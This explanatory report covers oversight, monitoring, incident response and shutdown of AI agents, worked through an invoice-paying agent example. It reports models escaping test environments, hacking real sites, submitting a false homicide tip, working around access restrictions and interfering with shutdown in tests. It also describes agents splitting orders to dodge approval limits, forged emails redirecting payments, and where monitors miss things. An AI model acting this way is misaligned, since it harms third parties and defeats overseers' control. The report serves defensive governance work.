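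People also supervised complex work less. Across Anthropic's business customers, they were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude made these estimates, which are probably too high because it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by August, users were approving 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. This approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe. To tell whether users were reviewing carefully, Anthropic needed to know how they respond to dangerous commands.

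A coding study used 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so employees protecting their own company would probably do better, but they would have to do far better for approvals to be a dependable control. Commenting on the study in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent software developer Willison (2026) accepts that "confirmation fatigue is real" but points out that the automated check still let 11% through. Willison wants more independent confirmation of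 Anthropic's security claims and prefers to keep dangerous tools and data away from agents altogether.

### Missed errors without a flood of prompts

Fatigue is only part of the explanation. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people just six programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the available tests did not catch. The instructions had warned participants that these tests covered only basic functions.

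Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily found the problem when a failed test revealed it. A clerk's signature is therefore weak evidence that an invoice is right, even if the clerk sincerely believes it is.

Time and knowledge of the subject made more difference than confidence. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they didn't. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents didn't help. The manufacturer should prefer a reviewer who knows invoices well to one who knows the software well.

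Alertness also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These samples are too small to estimate how quickly it fades, but the results suggest that a warning at the start of a shift won't keep a reviewer careful until the end.

Over the longer term, reviewers may lose the skills they need. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that heavy use of automation weakens the judgement that oversight depends on. They want developers to add deliberate pauses to agents' interfaces, and employers to rotate reviewers, preserve their expertise and train them to recognise fatigue. At the manufacturer, each clerk could match twenty invoices by hand every month. This would take a couple of hours, and someone could then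 take over if the company had to switch the agent off.

### When more escalation makes oversight worse

If reviewers tire, sending them more cases can lower the number of errors they catch. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first C cases and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. After ℓ cases, reliability is

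max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Suppose C is 25 and ten of the month's thousand invoices are bad. A cautious filter flags 100 invoices, including nine of the bad ones. The clerk's average reliability over those 100 is about 56%, so if the bad invoices are spread evenly through the pile, the clerk catches about five. A stricter filter flags only 25 invoices, including seven of the bad ones, but the clerk is still fresh and catches all seven.

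Turan's simulation used 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately hard to judge. With a capacity of 25, dangerous actions got through 57% of the time when the reviewer saw every action and 42% when the reviewer saw 64% of them. Turan says that this result follows from the assumed curve and that only a study of real reviewers could confirm it. Anthropic's testers got worse with more prompts, as the model predicts, but they performed poorly from the start. In real companies, the quality of the first few reviews may matter more than the later decline.

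The model also omits a simple remedy, which is to spread the work across more people or more days. Four fresh clerks with 25 invoices each would catch all nine bad invoices in the larger pile. Escalating less is the right answer only if the company can't spread the work.

Attackers could exploit a tired reviewer too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. A fraudster might send dozens of odd but harmless invoices before the fraudulent one. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by holding all of a supplier's invoices once several are flagged and having one person examine them together.

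### Gates only for irreversible actions

Companies can require human approval only for irreversible actions. In Anthropic's February data, 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, the accounts-payable agent would need 80 approvals for its 10,000 actions.

The average is misleading for this agent, though, because every invoice ends in a payment. Requiring approval for each one would mean a thousand approvals, or 100 hours of proper review. The manufacturer needs a narrower rule, such as requiring approval for payments above $10,000 and for any payment to a recently changed account. If that covers 30 invoices a month, the reviews take three hours. As with purchase orders, the $10,000 limit should apply to a supplier's running total.

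Some products already vary the type of gate. The Singapore Consensus describes three tiers in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. The user must confirm actions with real-world consequences, must watch while the agent is on sensitive sites such as email, and can't use it for some high-risk tasks. Requiring the user to watch would not suit an overnight run, but blocking a task entirely is often a good choice, for example by removing the agent's permission to change bank accounts.

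Oversight also depends on what the reviewer sees. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans probably give people more to disagree with, so this doesn't prove that plan reviews catch more dangerous actions. Still, a clerk can decide whether to approve a payment given the invoice, the order and the agent's reason for paying, but usually can't given only the name of a tool call.

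### Sampling

For repetitive work, a reviewer can check a random sample. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), part of the state's AI use policy, states that sampling may be enough human review for processes such as reading text from scanned documents.

Sampling finds common errors reliably but often misses rare ones. Suppose the clerk checks 50 of the thousand invoices, which takes five hours. If the agent has applied a wrong discount to 100 invoices, the sample has an over 99% chance of including at least one of them. If there are ten unrelated bad invoices, that chance is about 40%, and for a single forged invoice it is 5%.

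The manufacturer should therefore use sampling to measure the agent's error rate and to look for faults that its triggers miss, but it shouldn't rely on sampling to stop fraud. The sample has to include invoices that raised no flag, because otherwise the manufacturer won't find those faults.

### Review by a second model

A second model can check every action without fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version of this check. A fast filter examines each action that the ordinary permission rules haven't cleared, and the model reasons more carefully about anything the filter flags. If it blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person has to take over.

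The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read. This would help with the forged email from the supposed valve supplier, because the reviewing model would never see the email and so the email couldn't influence its decision. It would see only that the manager had asked the agent to pay valid invoices and that the agent was trying to change a bank account. It might well block the change as unauthorised, but it would have the same reason to block a genuine change.

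The early version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. At a 0.4% false-alarm rate, the accounts-payable agent would be wrongly blocked about 40 times over its 10,000 actions, so a limit of twenty blocks would probably stop it about halfway through the night. A company with long runs should set such a limit per invoice or per hour.

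Anthropic says the check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, which fits the Berkeley profile's advice to use supervising agents in lower-stakes settings. But the experiment with paid testers shows that a person's approval isn't necessarily safer when the stakes are high. For large payments, the manufacturer should have the model check everything first, then give the clerk a short list of cases and enough time to review each one.

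A second model could also prepare that list. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether monitors can find important choices that a long-running agent never showed its user and can point to the evidence. For example, the agent may have assumed that "valve kit" on an invoice meant a particular order. A clerk could check that assumption in a minute but would be unlikely to find it among 10,000 log entries.

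### Tighter task limits

The manufacturer could also give the agent smaller batches, such as 50 invoices on each of 20 working nights instead of a thousand in one night at the end of the month. If 5% need review, the clerk gets two or three each morning, which takes about 15 minutes. The monthly total is still five hours, but the clerk never has to review 50 invoices in a row. If the agent makes a serious error, the damage is also limited to one night's payments, provided someone checks before the next run.

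Dividing the work into smaller tasks is probably the cheapest improvement available to the manufacturer, since it needs no new software and many invoices arrive throughout the month anyway. It works less well for tasks that don't divide neatly, such as investigating a security breach. For those, a company can still limit how much time, money or how many calls the agent can use before it has to stop and report.

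### Oversight that grows with autonomy and stakes

According to Wallsten and Oh Lam's summary of the comments to NIST, a common position was that human oversight should increase with an agent's autonomy and the stakes of its actions. ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta supported some version of this. Docusign gave the example of an agent that renews a $1 million contract without a checkpoint.

People already supervise coding agents selectively to some extent. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four coding sessions in parallel and checks in only when necessary, but reviews work that affects other teams before it goes out.

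The principle is sound, but a company could easily apply it by adding more approval prompts as the stakes rise. For the $1 million renewal, it would be better to have one review by someone who knows the contract, has an hour to read it, and has the power to refuse. Ten prompts during the agent's work would take more of the reviewer's attention and might catch fewer problems.

Anthropic goes further and argues that policymakers should focus on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action. This position suits Anthropic commercially, but the results from Dissanayake and colleagues, who don't work for the company, also suggest that having a person involved is not enough. A company can easily claim that its oversight is effective. The manufacturer can test that claim with its twenty planted invoices, provided the test payments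 can't leave the company. If the clerk catches only eight, the manufacturer should shorten the runs or lower the payment limits until the clerk has caught up, and then plant another twenty.

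## Monitoring, incident response and shutdown

Planted invoices show how well a reviewer works on the day of the test. While the agent is in use, the company also has to notice when the agent's behaviour changes, stop it and work out what happened. The Cloud Security Alliance's draft proposes telemetry (data that software records automatically about an agent's activity) for detecting changes, and incident playbooks for stopping the agent and investigating.

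### Five measures

The Alliance proposes tracking an agent's action rate, requests for more permission, calls across boundaries, delegation depth and exceptions. The table uses illustrative figures for the manufacturer's accounts-payable agent, which is assumed to run in nightly batches of 50 invoices.

| Measure | Normal night | Reading that needs attention |
|---|---|---|
| Action rate | 10 tool calls per invoice | 40 calls on one invoice, because the agent keeps repeating a failed step |
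| Requests for more permission | None | A request for access to the payroll |
| Calls across boundaries | 5 emails to suppliers | 60 emails to suppliers |
| Delegation depth | 1, from main agent to sub-agent | 2, because the sub-agent has started another agent |
| Exceptions | 2 or 3 invoices set aside | 7 or more set aside |

The company approved a design with only one layer of sub-agents, so the scaffolding can block a delegation depth of 2 the first time it occurs, without comparing it to past activity. Action rate and exceptions need a baseline, a record of what is normal. The company should calculate this baseline per invoice so that a busy night doesn't set off an alarm.

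Suppose the agent has been setting aside 5% of invoices, an average of 2.5 a night. An alarm that goes off at 7 or more would be triggered by chance about once every 85 nights. If a fault doubled the true rate to 10%, that alarm would take about four nights on average to catch it. An alarm set at 5 would catch the fault in about two nights, but it would also give a false alarm about once every ten nights.

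None of the five measures would catch the forged email from the valve supplier, because the agent reads one message, edits one record and schedules one payment, just as it would for a genuine change of bank. Counting actions can detect faults that change the amount or type of activity, but the company needs its other controls to catch the rest.

### Drift and legitimate change

A rolling baseline, which updates itself, can hide a slow change. Suppose the agent gradually does less checking, and its tool calls per invoice fall by 6% a month. After eight months they have dropped from 10 to about 6. Software that raises an alarm only when a month differs by 10% from the previous one will miss this decline. If the company instead compares each month with the figure from when it approved the agent, the alarm goes off in the second month, when the total fall reaches about 12%. The rolling baseline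 is still worth keeping alongside the fixed one, because it is better at detecting a sudden fault on top of a change the company has already accepted.

The fall might also be good news. Perhaps several suppliers switched to a tidier invoice format that takes fewer steps to read. The manufacturer can find out in four steps:

1. Compare the timing with a record of changes to the model, its instructions, its tools and the list of suppliers.
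2. Rerun 100 old invoices in a copy of the company's systems that can't send money. If the agent still makes 10 calls per invoice on these, the invoices have changed and the agent hasn't.
3. If it now makes 6, rerun them with the agent's memory empty. A return to 10 points to its stored notes, and no change points to the model, instructions or tools.
4. Look at which calls have disappeared. Dropping a duplicate search is an improvement, while dropping the comparison with the purchase order is a fault.

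A named person should reset the fixed baseline only after that. Preparation makes this much faster. Saul (2026), who manages the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents, advises companies to write down in advance how a system degrades, what drift looks like and where a compromise could be mistaken for normal behaviour.

### The privacy cost of full logs

To rerun old invoices or investigate an incident, the company needs the emails the agent read, the inputs it gave its tools and the results, not just counts. For an invoice agent, these records include bank details and the names of suppliers' staff, and for an agent that handles sick leave, they would include employees' medical information. A full log creates a second copy of this data, which more people can read and a thief can steal.

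Leaving data out of logs to protect privacy can make incidents harder to investigate. Microsoft warns in its advice on responding to AI incidents that "privacy-by-design defaults further narrow the forensic record". That record is already thin because standard security monitoring doesn't capture signals such as anomalous patterns in a model's output.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the five counts for years, since they contain little personal data, and to keep the full content for a shorter time, encrypted and accessible only to a named investigator. The length of that shorter period should depend on how long incidents go unnoticed. In August 2026, Anthropic found a serious incident that had happened in January. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no logs of that incident left to examine. The manufacturer could keep outgoing messages and changes to records for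 longer than the documents the agent read, because the messages and changes show what harm the agent did, while the documents contain most of the private material.

### An incident from alarm to restart

The Alliance's playbooks cover detection, automatic suspension, investigation, repair and, finally, the agent's retirement. Suppose the accounts-payable agent has stored a badly worded note about confirming prices with suppliers. One night it starts emailing everyone on file, and some of the emails quote one supplier's prices to another. Its cross-boundary calls exceed a limit of 15.

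Nobody is awake, so the software suspends the agent. It revokes the agent's credentials, blocks outgoing email and copies the memory and logs to storage the agent can't reach. It makes these copies before any cleanup because deleting the faulty note would also delete the best evidence of what went wrong.

Automatic suspension is worthwhile if p × L is greater than C, where p is the chance that the alarm is real, L is the loss that stopping would prevent and C is the cost of stopping. If a night's delay would cost $300 in staff time and missed discounts, and a real incident left until morning would cost $20,000, the manufacturer should suspend the agent whenever the chance of a real incident is above 1.5%. In a power station, an abrupt stop could cost more than the fault. Saul therefore recommends preparing a decision tree that covers both what a company can isolate without breaking production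 and the cost of doing nothing.

In the morning, an investigator works backwards from the first unusual email to the turn of the agent's loop that produced it, then to the note, then to whatever led the agent to write the note. Microsoft points out that training data, retrieved documents and the user's context can combine to cause a problem, so an inquiry may narrow down the factors without tracing the problem to a single defect. The repair should therefore block the harmful result whatever caused it. The manufacturer deletes the note and restricts the agent to email templates that have no field for prices. It also notifies the suppliers whose prices leaked, reruns the old invoices and restarts the agent on a batch of five with a clerk watching. If the agent fails again, the company retires it.

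### The October 2026 key practices

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations and websites. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance on this kind of incident, with ten voluntary practices in five stages.

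| Stage | Practices | A version for the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Organisational and staff readiness | Limit the sites the agent can reach, and rehearse a shutdown |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Validating and securing the monitors | Track the five measures, and plant a fault to test the alarms |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence<br>6. Mitigating and shutting down the activity | Copy the logs and memory, and suspend the agent |
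| Recover | 7. Strengthening containment before resuming | Rerun old invoices before restarting |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties<br>9. Notifying government<br>10. Sharing information publicly | Tell the suppliers, and any agency involved |

The technical controls rest on the pessimistic assumption that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The agencies therefore recommend routing network access through a monitored gateway, with a strict list of permitted destinations where possible. They also recommend single-use infrastructure, which the operator discards after a task. This stops an agent from leaving anything behind for its next run, but it also destroys the evidence unless the logs are stored elsewhere.

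The agencies define a control incident as significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's limits or oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the actions, so actions that result from prompt injection count as instructed and fall outside the definition. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. The table applies both definitions to the invoice agent and to Koch's purchasing agent.

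| Event | Likely category |
|---|---|
| A forged email leads the agent to change a supplier's bank account | Cybersecurity incident, because an attacker supplied the instruction |
| The agent splits a €12,000 purchase into three orders, each below the approval limit | Control incident, if the company considers it significant |
| The agent tries to call a refund tool outside its scope, and the scaffolding blocks the call | Near-miss |
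| The agent pays Northfield Valve Services instead of Northfield Valves | Probably none of these, since it stayed within its controls |

The manufacturer will see events like the mistaken payment to Northfield Valve Services most often, so its incident plan needs an extra category for harmful errors. The plan should also take its wording on control incidents from the guidance rather than from the NSA (2026) press release, which describes them as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. That description would include the forged email but exclude many near-misses and contained incidents.

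The practices fill some of the gaps that the two agent profiles identify. The Alliance complained that the AI RMF lacks runtime monitoring, and NIST now has two practices on it, one of which covers testing the monitor as well as the agent. Limits on communication between agents support Berkeley's advice on groups of agents. But none of the ten practices covers rating autonomy or reducing permissions as agents delegate. The agencies want organisations to score the severity of incidents, yet they list severity scores as future work. The practices also do not solve the measurement problem that Madkour and colleagues acknowledge.

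### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four types of behaviour that the company found in its Claude models. The models exploited a basic flaw in a server's software, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had notified each agency.

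One of the forms that Anthropic's AI model submitted was for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. In its false tip, the model wrote "I may have information regarding this case", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) dates the tip to July and reports that the site marked it as spam. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

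A monitored gateway would have caught the tip soonest. Of the Alliance's five measures, only the count of calls across boundaries would have registered the submission, and it would have risen by just one. Submitting one form barely changes an agent's action rate and needs no extra permission or sub-agent. The gateway therefore has to check the content and destination of outgoing data. A rule that held any form addressed to a site outside an approved list would have stopped the tip before it reached the police, and an alert on the same rule would have notified a person within minutes.

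The rule also covers search boxes, which is a drawback because an agent doing research may use hundreds of them. Anthropic could exempt search pages and hold forms that report something, apply for something or buy something. A model could sort the forms, though it would make some errors.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A small sample will probably miss a single bad form. Anthropic has since built a classifier that blocks an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access, so it might still have missed this tip if the model had permission to be online. In October, Anthropic took the cruder but more certain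 step of suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Later searches can also miss incidents. When OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models on 21 July, Anthropic began the review described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access, including the January incident. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This does not rule out milder cases, such as a false tip.

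One person spending a minute on each of 9.2 million transcripts would need about 77 working years, so some reliance on AI reviewers is unavoidable. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI to monitor models under test because of the volume of data. Johnson reports that the October guidance cautions against relying on AI monitoring alone. An invoice company's gateway might hold only five messages a night, few enough for a clerk to read them all.

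### Affected third parties

Philadelphia's police could hardly have reported the problem, because the tip looked like spam and the sentence ABC News quotes does not identify the sender as an AI agent. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a channel for outsiders to report incidents, but outsiders can use it only if they know whose agent contacted them. The manufacturer could fix this for its own agent by adding a line to every outgoing email with the company's name, a statement that an AI agent wrote the message, and an address for complaints.

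In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece of 3 December, Parnes (2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The criticism is largely fair, although the guidance does include a practice on coordinating with affected parties. Every practice is voluntary and addressed to the organisation that trains, tests or runs the agent. That organisation decides whether an event was significant, and the answer may embarrass it. The guidance gives affected parties, such as a supplier whose prices leaked, no right to be told.

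There is an economic reason to expect this gap. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that AI developers' policies focus on preventing incidents and neglect coordinated response because a few organisations bear the costs of preparing while the benefits spread widely. Mengesha proposes mechanisms like those used in nuclear safety and pandemic planning, such as shared protocols and having organisations exchange their "if this happens, we will do that" plans. The manufacturer could do the same on a small scale by agreeing with its largest suppliers on whom to call and how soon.

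NIST has started to examine who should do what. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises Internal Report 8621, which covers a workshop in May with more than 400 participants. The report deals with attacks on AI systems and also with harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, so it would include the mistaken Northfield payment that the October definitions probably leave out. Its areas for future work include:

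- updating NIST's incident response guidelines, including SP 800-61
- new resources to help model developers prepare
- monitoring, collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents
- clarifying responsibilities among developers, deployers and users

These are still plans, so companies can't follow them yet. Most probably have a lot to do in the meantime. In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, told NIST's audience that few organisations are prepared to respond to AI failures. It runs tabletop exercises in which staff talk through an imaginary incident. An afternoon exercise of this kind would suit a small company.

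### Stopping an agent and its sub-agents

PPC Land reports that the Berkeley profile, under Govern 1.7 and Manage 2.4, bases the choice between partial and complete shutdown on the severity of the problem. According to Stanford Law School's commentary, the profile also recommends manual shutdown as a last resort and safeguards to prevent an agent from getting around a shutdown. The manufacturer might prepare four kinds of stop.

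| What the company stops | What still works |
|---|---|
| One tool, such as payments | Matching invoices and drafting payments |
| One supplier's invoices | Everything for the other suppliers |
| Every tool that changes a record, sends a message or moves money | Reading and reporting |
| The main agent, its sub-agents and all queued work | Staff pay urgent invoices by hand |

The choice between a partial and a full stop should depend on whether the company knows which part is faulty, as well as on severity. If the agent emails too many suppliers because of a note that someone has already found, blocking email is enough. If nobody knows why it is sending the emails, the cause may also affect its other tools, so stopping the agent entirely is safer, even if the harm so far is small.

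Stanford Law School's commentary objects that Berkeley's guidance treats shutdown as though it ended a single entity. By the time someone stops an agent, it may have handed tasks and keys to others, and "killing the parent does not recall the children". The objection is right, as the accounts-payable agent shows. Suppose it has given ten invoices to ten copies of the sub-agent and scheduled 40 payments for Friday. If an employee then ends the main agent's program, the ten copies keep running, and the bank still sends all 40 payments on Friday.

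The company should therefore stop the task as well as the program. Each credential and queued payment can carry the same task number, so that one command revokes every credential and freezes every payment with that number. As a backup, each sub-agent can run on a lease that it must renew every minute from a central service. If the service stops renewing leases, every sub-agent stops within a minute. If each agent instead renewed its lease from the agent above it, a chain of five could take up to five minutes to stop. Neither method can stop a supplier's agent, though the manufacturer can stop accepting its messages.

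The commentary proposes similar layers: rollback, quarantine, a stop that also saves the agent's state, protection for messages between agents, and limits on spending and frequency that apply before anyone needs the stop. None of this requires a new outcome in the framework. Manage 2.4 covers deactivating "AI systems", and the October guidance defines an agent system broadly enough to include its sub-agents.

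Some models have interfered with shutdown mechanisms in tests, so the stop control should operate in the finance software and the credential service, where the agent has no access. The manufacturer should also measure how long a stop takes, for example by setting a two-minute limit, ordering a full stop during a test run and counting every action any agent takes afterwards.

### Retiring an agent

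Retiring an agent stops it permanently and requires more cleanup, which in the Alliance's playbook includes the agent's memory and credentials. The manufacturer would revoke the credentials of the main agent and the sub-agent, cancel their scheduled jobs, remove any email forwarding set up for them and close the entry in the register.

Memory is harder to deal with, because the company has reasons both to keep it and to delete it. It may be evidence in a dispute over a payment, but it also contains suppliers' details, which the company shouldn't hold for longer than it needs. A sealed copy with a deletion date would satisfy both. The replacement agent shouldn't get all of the old agent's notes, or it may start with the same fault that led to the shutdown. It should get only facts that an employee has confirmed, such as a supplier's payment terms.

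After the manufacturer retires the agent, the finance software should keep rejecting the old credentials and raise an alarm whenever something tries to use them. The manufacturer should also search its list of scheduled jobs on the day it retires the agent, because a forgotten job that runs only at the end of the financial year could go eleven months without triggering an alarm.

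## Whether a profile can be enforced, audited and shown to work

The manufacturer can test whether a retired agent's password still works, or measure how long a shutdown takes. Testing whether the company follows a profile is harder, because most of a profile's sentences state an aim but no mechanism. For example, software can't enforce "Payments above a limit need approval", and an auditor can't check it, until someone decides what counts as one payment, whose approval is enough and which record will prove it was given.

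### One requirement, from aim to evidence

Koch proposes a method for making these decisions. It distinguishes between a company's aim, the technical controls that serve it, the controls that can intervene while the agent is running, and the evidence that the controls worked. Companies often confuse these, and Koch warns that a company can satisfy a governance framework while its agent has no meaningful controls at runtime.

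In the purchasing example, the agent needs human approval for purchases above €5,000, so that a person answers for every large purchase. The limit is illustrative, and neither NIST nor the standards body ISO sets one. At the design stage, the company could give the agent a credential that lets it draft orders but not send them, so every order has to pass through the purchasing software. At runtime, the software checks each order and holds any that needs approval. Afterwards, the log contains the approval, the requester's identity and the time, in a form that nobody can edit.

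Koch writes each control as seven parts, ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩. The table shows these parts for the approval rule, with a running total to catch the three €4,000 orders.

| Part | Meaning | The approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| a | Who acts | The purchasing agent or any of its sub-agents |
| x | The action | Sending a purchase order |
| r | What the action affects | The company's money |
| φ | The condition | The order takes the vendor's 30-day total above €5,000 |
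| δ | The decision | Hold the order and ask a person |
| ε | The evidence | The approval, the requester's identity and the time |
| o | The accountable owner | The head of purchasing |

The software adds the value of a new order to the amount the company has ordered from that vendor in the past 30 days. It sends the order if the total is 5,000 or less and otherwise holds it.

Even this rule leaves gaps. Suppose two sub-agents each submit a €4,000 order to the same new vendor at the same time. If the software checks both orders before recording either, it reads S = 0 both times and sends both orders, totaling €8,000. It has to add the first order to S before it checks the second. The approval also has to specify the vendor and the amount, or the agent could get approval for a €6,000 order and then change it to €60,000. Someone also has to decide whether the limit includes sales tax.

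It is better for an auditor to start from the bank statement than to rely on the approval log alone, because an order that bypassed the check would leave no entry in the log. The auditor can list every vendor that received more than €5,000 in a 30-day period and look for the matching approvals.

### Requirements that don't become rules

Koch gives six criteria for deciding whether software can enforce a requirement while an agent runs. The harm must be one that needs to be prevented in advance, the software must have access to the relevant facts beforehand, and the rule must be precise. The case for enforcement is stronger if the decision takes little human judgement, mistakes are hard to undo and the log can clearly show what happened.

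The approval rule does well on all six, but fair treatment of suppliers does badly on most of them. Koch puts proportionality, acceptability to people and effects on society in the same group as fair treatment.

A company can replace such a requirement with something measurable. For example, the manufacturer could require that small suppliers wait no more than five days longer for payment than large ones. This limit would catch the agent that keeps querying small suppliers' invoices, but the agent could also meet it by paying large suppliers later. Koch describes the general danger as narrowing a broad requirement "into a misleading heuristic". The measurement is still useful as a warning if a person investigates the cause and the company doesn't treat the five-day limit as its definition of fairness.

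The method is a sensible way to review a design, but nobody has shown that it makes agents safer. Koch calls for tests on real deployments. Koch also worked partly from public summaries of the ISO standards rather than their full text.

### AAGATE

The Cloud Security Alliance maps its profile to AAGATE, a software architecture for enforcing this kind of rule. The Alliance also published AAGATE, so the mapping is not independent evidence that either is sound. AAGATE also relies on two of the Alliance's guides, one for identifying threats and one for testing agents by attacking them.

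*AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that sends every outside action through one gateway. To make a payment, an agent puts a request in a queue. The gateway checks the request against lists of permitted actions and limits on frequency, carries it out if the rules allow, and logs the request and the response. A second agent, built on a different model, reviews the plans of high-risk agents. If it raises a critical alert, an orchestrating agent can cut off the reviewed agent's network access.

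The single gateway is the best part of the design, because it enforces rules outside the model and gives an auditor one place to look. The way AAGATE gets its rules is less convincing. A language model translates laws and company policies into Rego, a programming language for access rules. The model could easily turn the approval requirement into a check on each order, which would match the wording but let the three €4,000 orders through. Huang and colleagues make the security team responsible for signing rules and controlling changes. That team should also test each rule on cases such as orders of €5,000 and €5,001 and a split order before signing it.

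AAGATE can also publish hourly cryptographic proofs that the number of logged incidents is within an agreed limit. Huang and colleagues call this "mathematically verifiable" compliance. But the proof covers only what is in the log, so it will still be valid if a payment bypasses the gateway or the monitor doesn't recognise the payment as an incident.

The paper's claim that the platform makes every action "logged, validated, and reversible" is also too strong, since no platform can recall an email that a supplier has already read. The paper has screenshots of a prototype and detailed tables of who is responsible for what, but no figures for attacks stopped, legitimate actions blocked or delays added. It came out five months before the Alliance's profile, so it could not have tested the profile's effects.

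### From a named risk to an audit grade

Galdon Clavell and colleagues at the auditing company Eticas show how an auditor can turn a named risk into a grade. Their example is the risk that a model reveals personal data a user has given it. Using published benchmark results for an old version of GPT-4, they compare three tests of increasing difficulty. The model revealed email addresses in 0% of trials when it saw no example of such a leak, 51% after one example and 84% after three. They convert each rate to a severity from 0 to 5 and grade the model on the worst, which gives it an E, the lowest grade.

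The average of the three rates is 45%, which would hide the good result and the very bad one. The approval rule needs the same treatment. An auditor could submit 100 single orders above the limit, 100 split orders and 100 orders divided between sub-agents. If the software held every order in the first two groups but let through 60 in the third, the average failure rate would be 20%. The company needs to know about the 60% failure rate in the third group, because a fraudster will use whichever method works.

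The thresholds behind the grades are a matter of judgement. Eticas gives the worst severity grade to a model that reveals data from the current conversation in 60% of trials, but the threshold is 30% for data memorised in training, because users don't know that the second kind of leak is possible. For unapproved payments, a single success might justify the worst grade. If a profile leaves these thresholds to each auditor, customers won't be able to compare the grades.

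Eticas's auditors matched the risk categories to 18 frameworks by hand, and they call the matches tentative. A framework gets a "close" match if it closely covers at least one risk in the category, so the counts show only whether a framework addresses a subject, not how well.

| Risk category | Frameworks with a close match | Weaker match only | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and confidentiality | 12 | 1 | 5 |
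| Security and misuse | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| AI agents | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Environmental impact | 4 | 0 | 14 |

The AI RMF has only a weaker match for agents, and NIST's generative AI profile has none. The Berkeley profile was not among the 18.

The gap is real but smaller than the count of 11 suggests. Four of the 11 are technical standards that each cover a single subject, such as transparency or bias, so there is no reason to expect them to cover agents. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call the pattern for agents the "starkest", but environmental impact has fewer close matches. They also write that only four frameworks cover agents directly, all from 2025 or later, but their table includes a fifth, from 2024. These corrections don't change the main finding that a company auditing an agent against the EU's AI Act or the AI RMF alone will miss risks that newer documents include.

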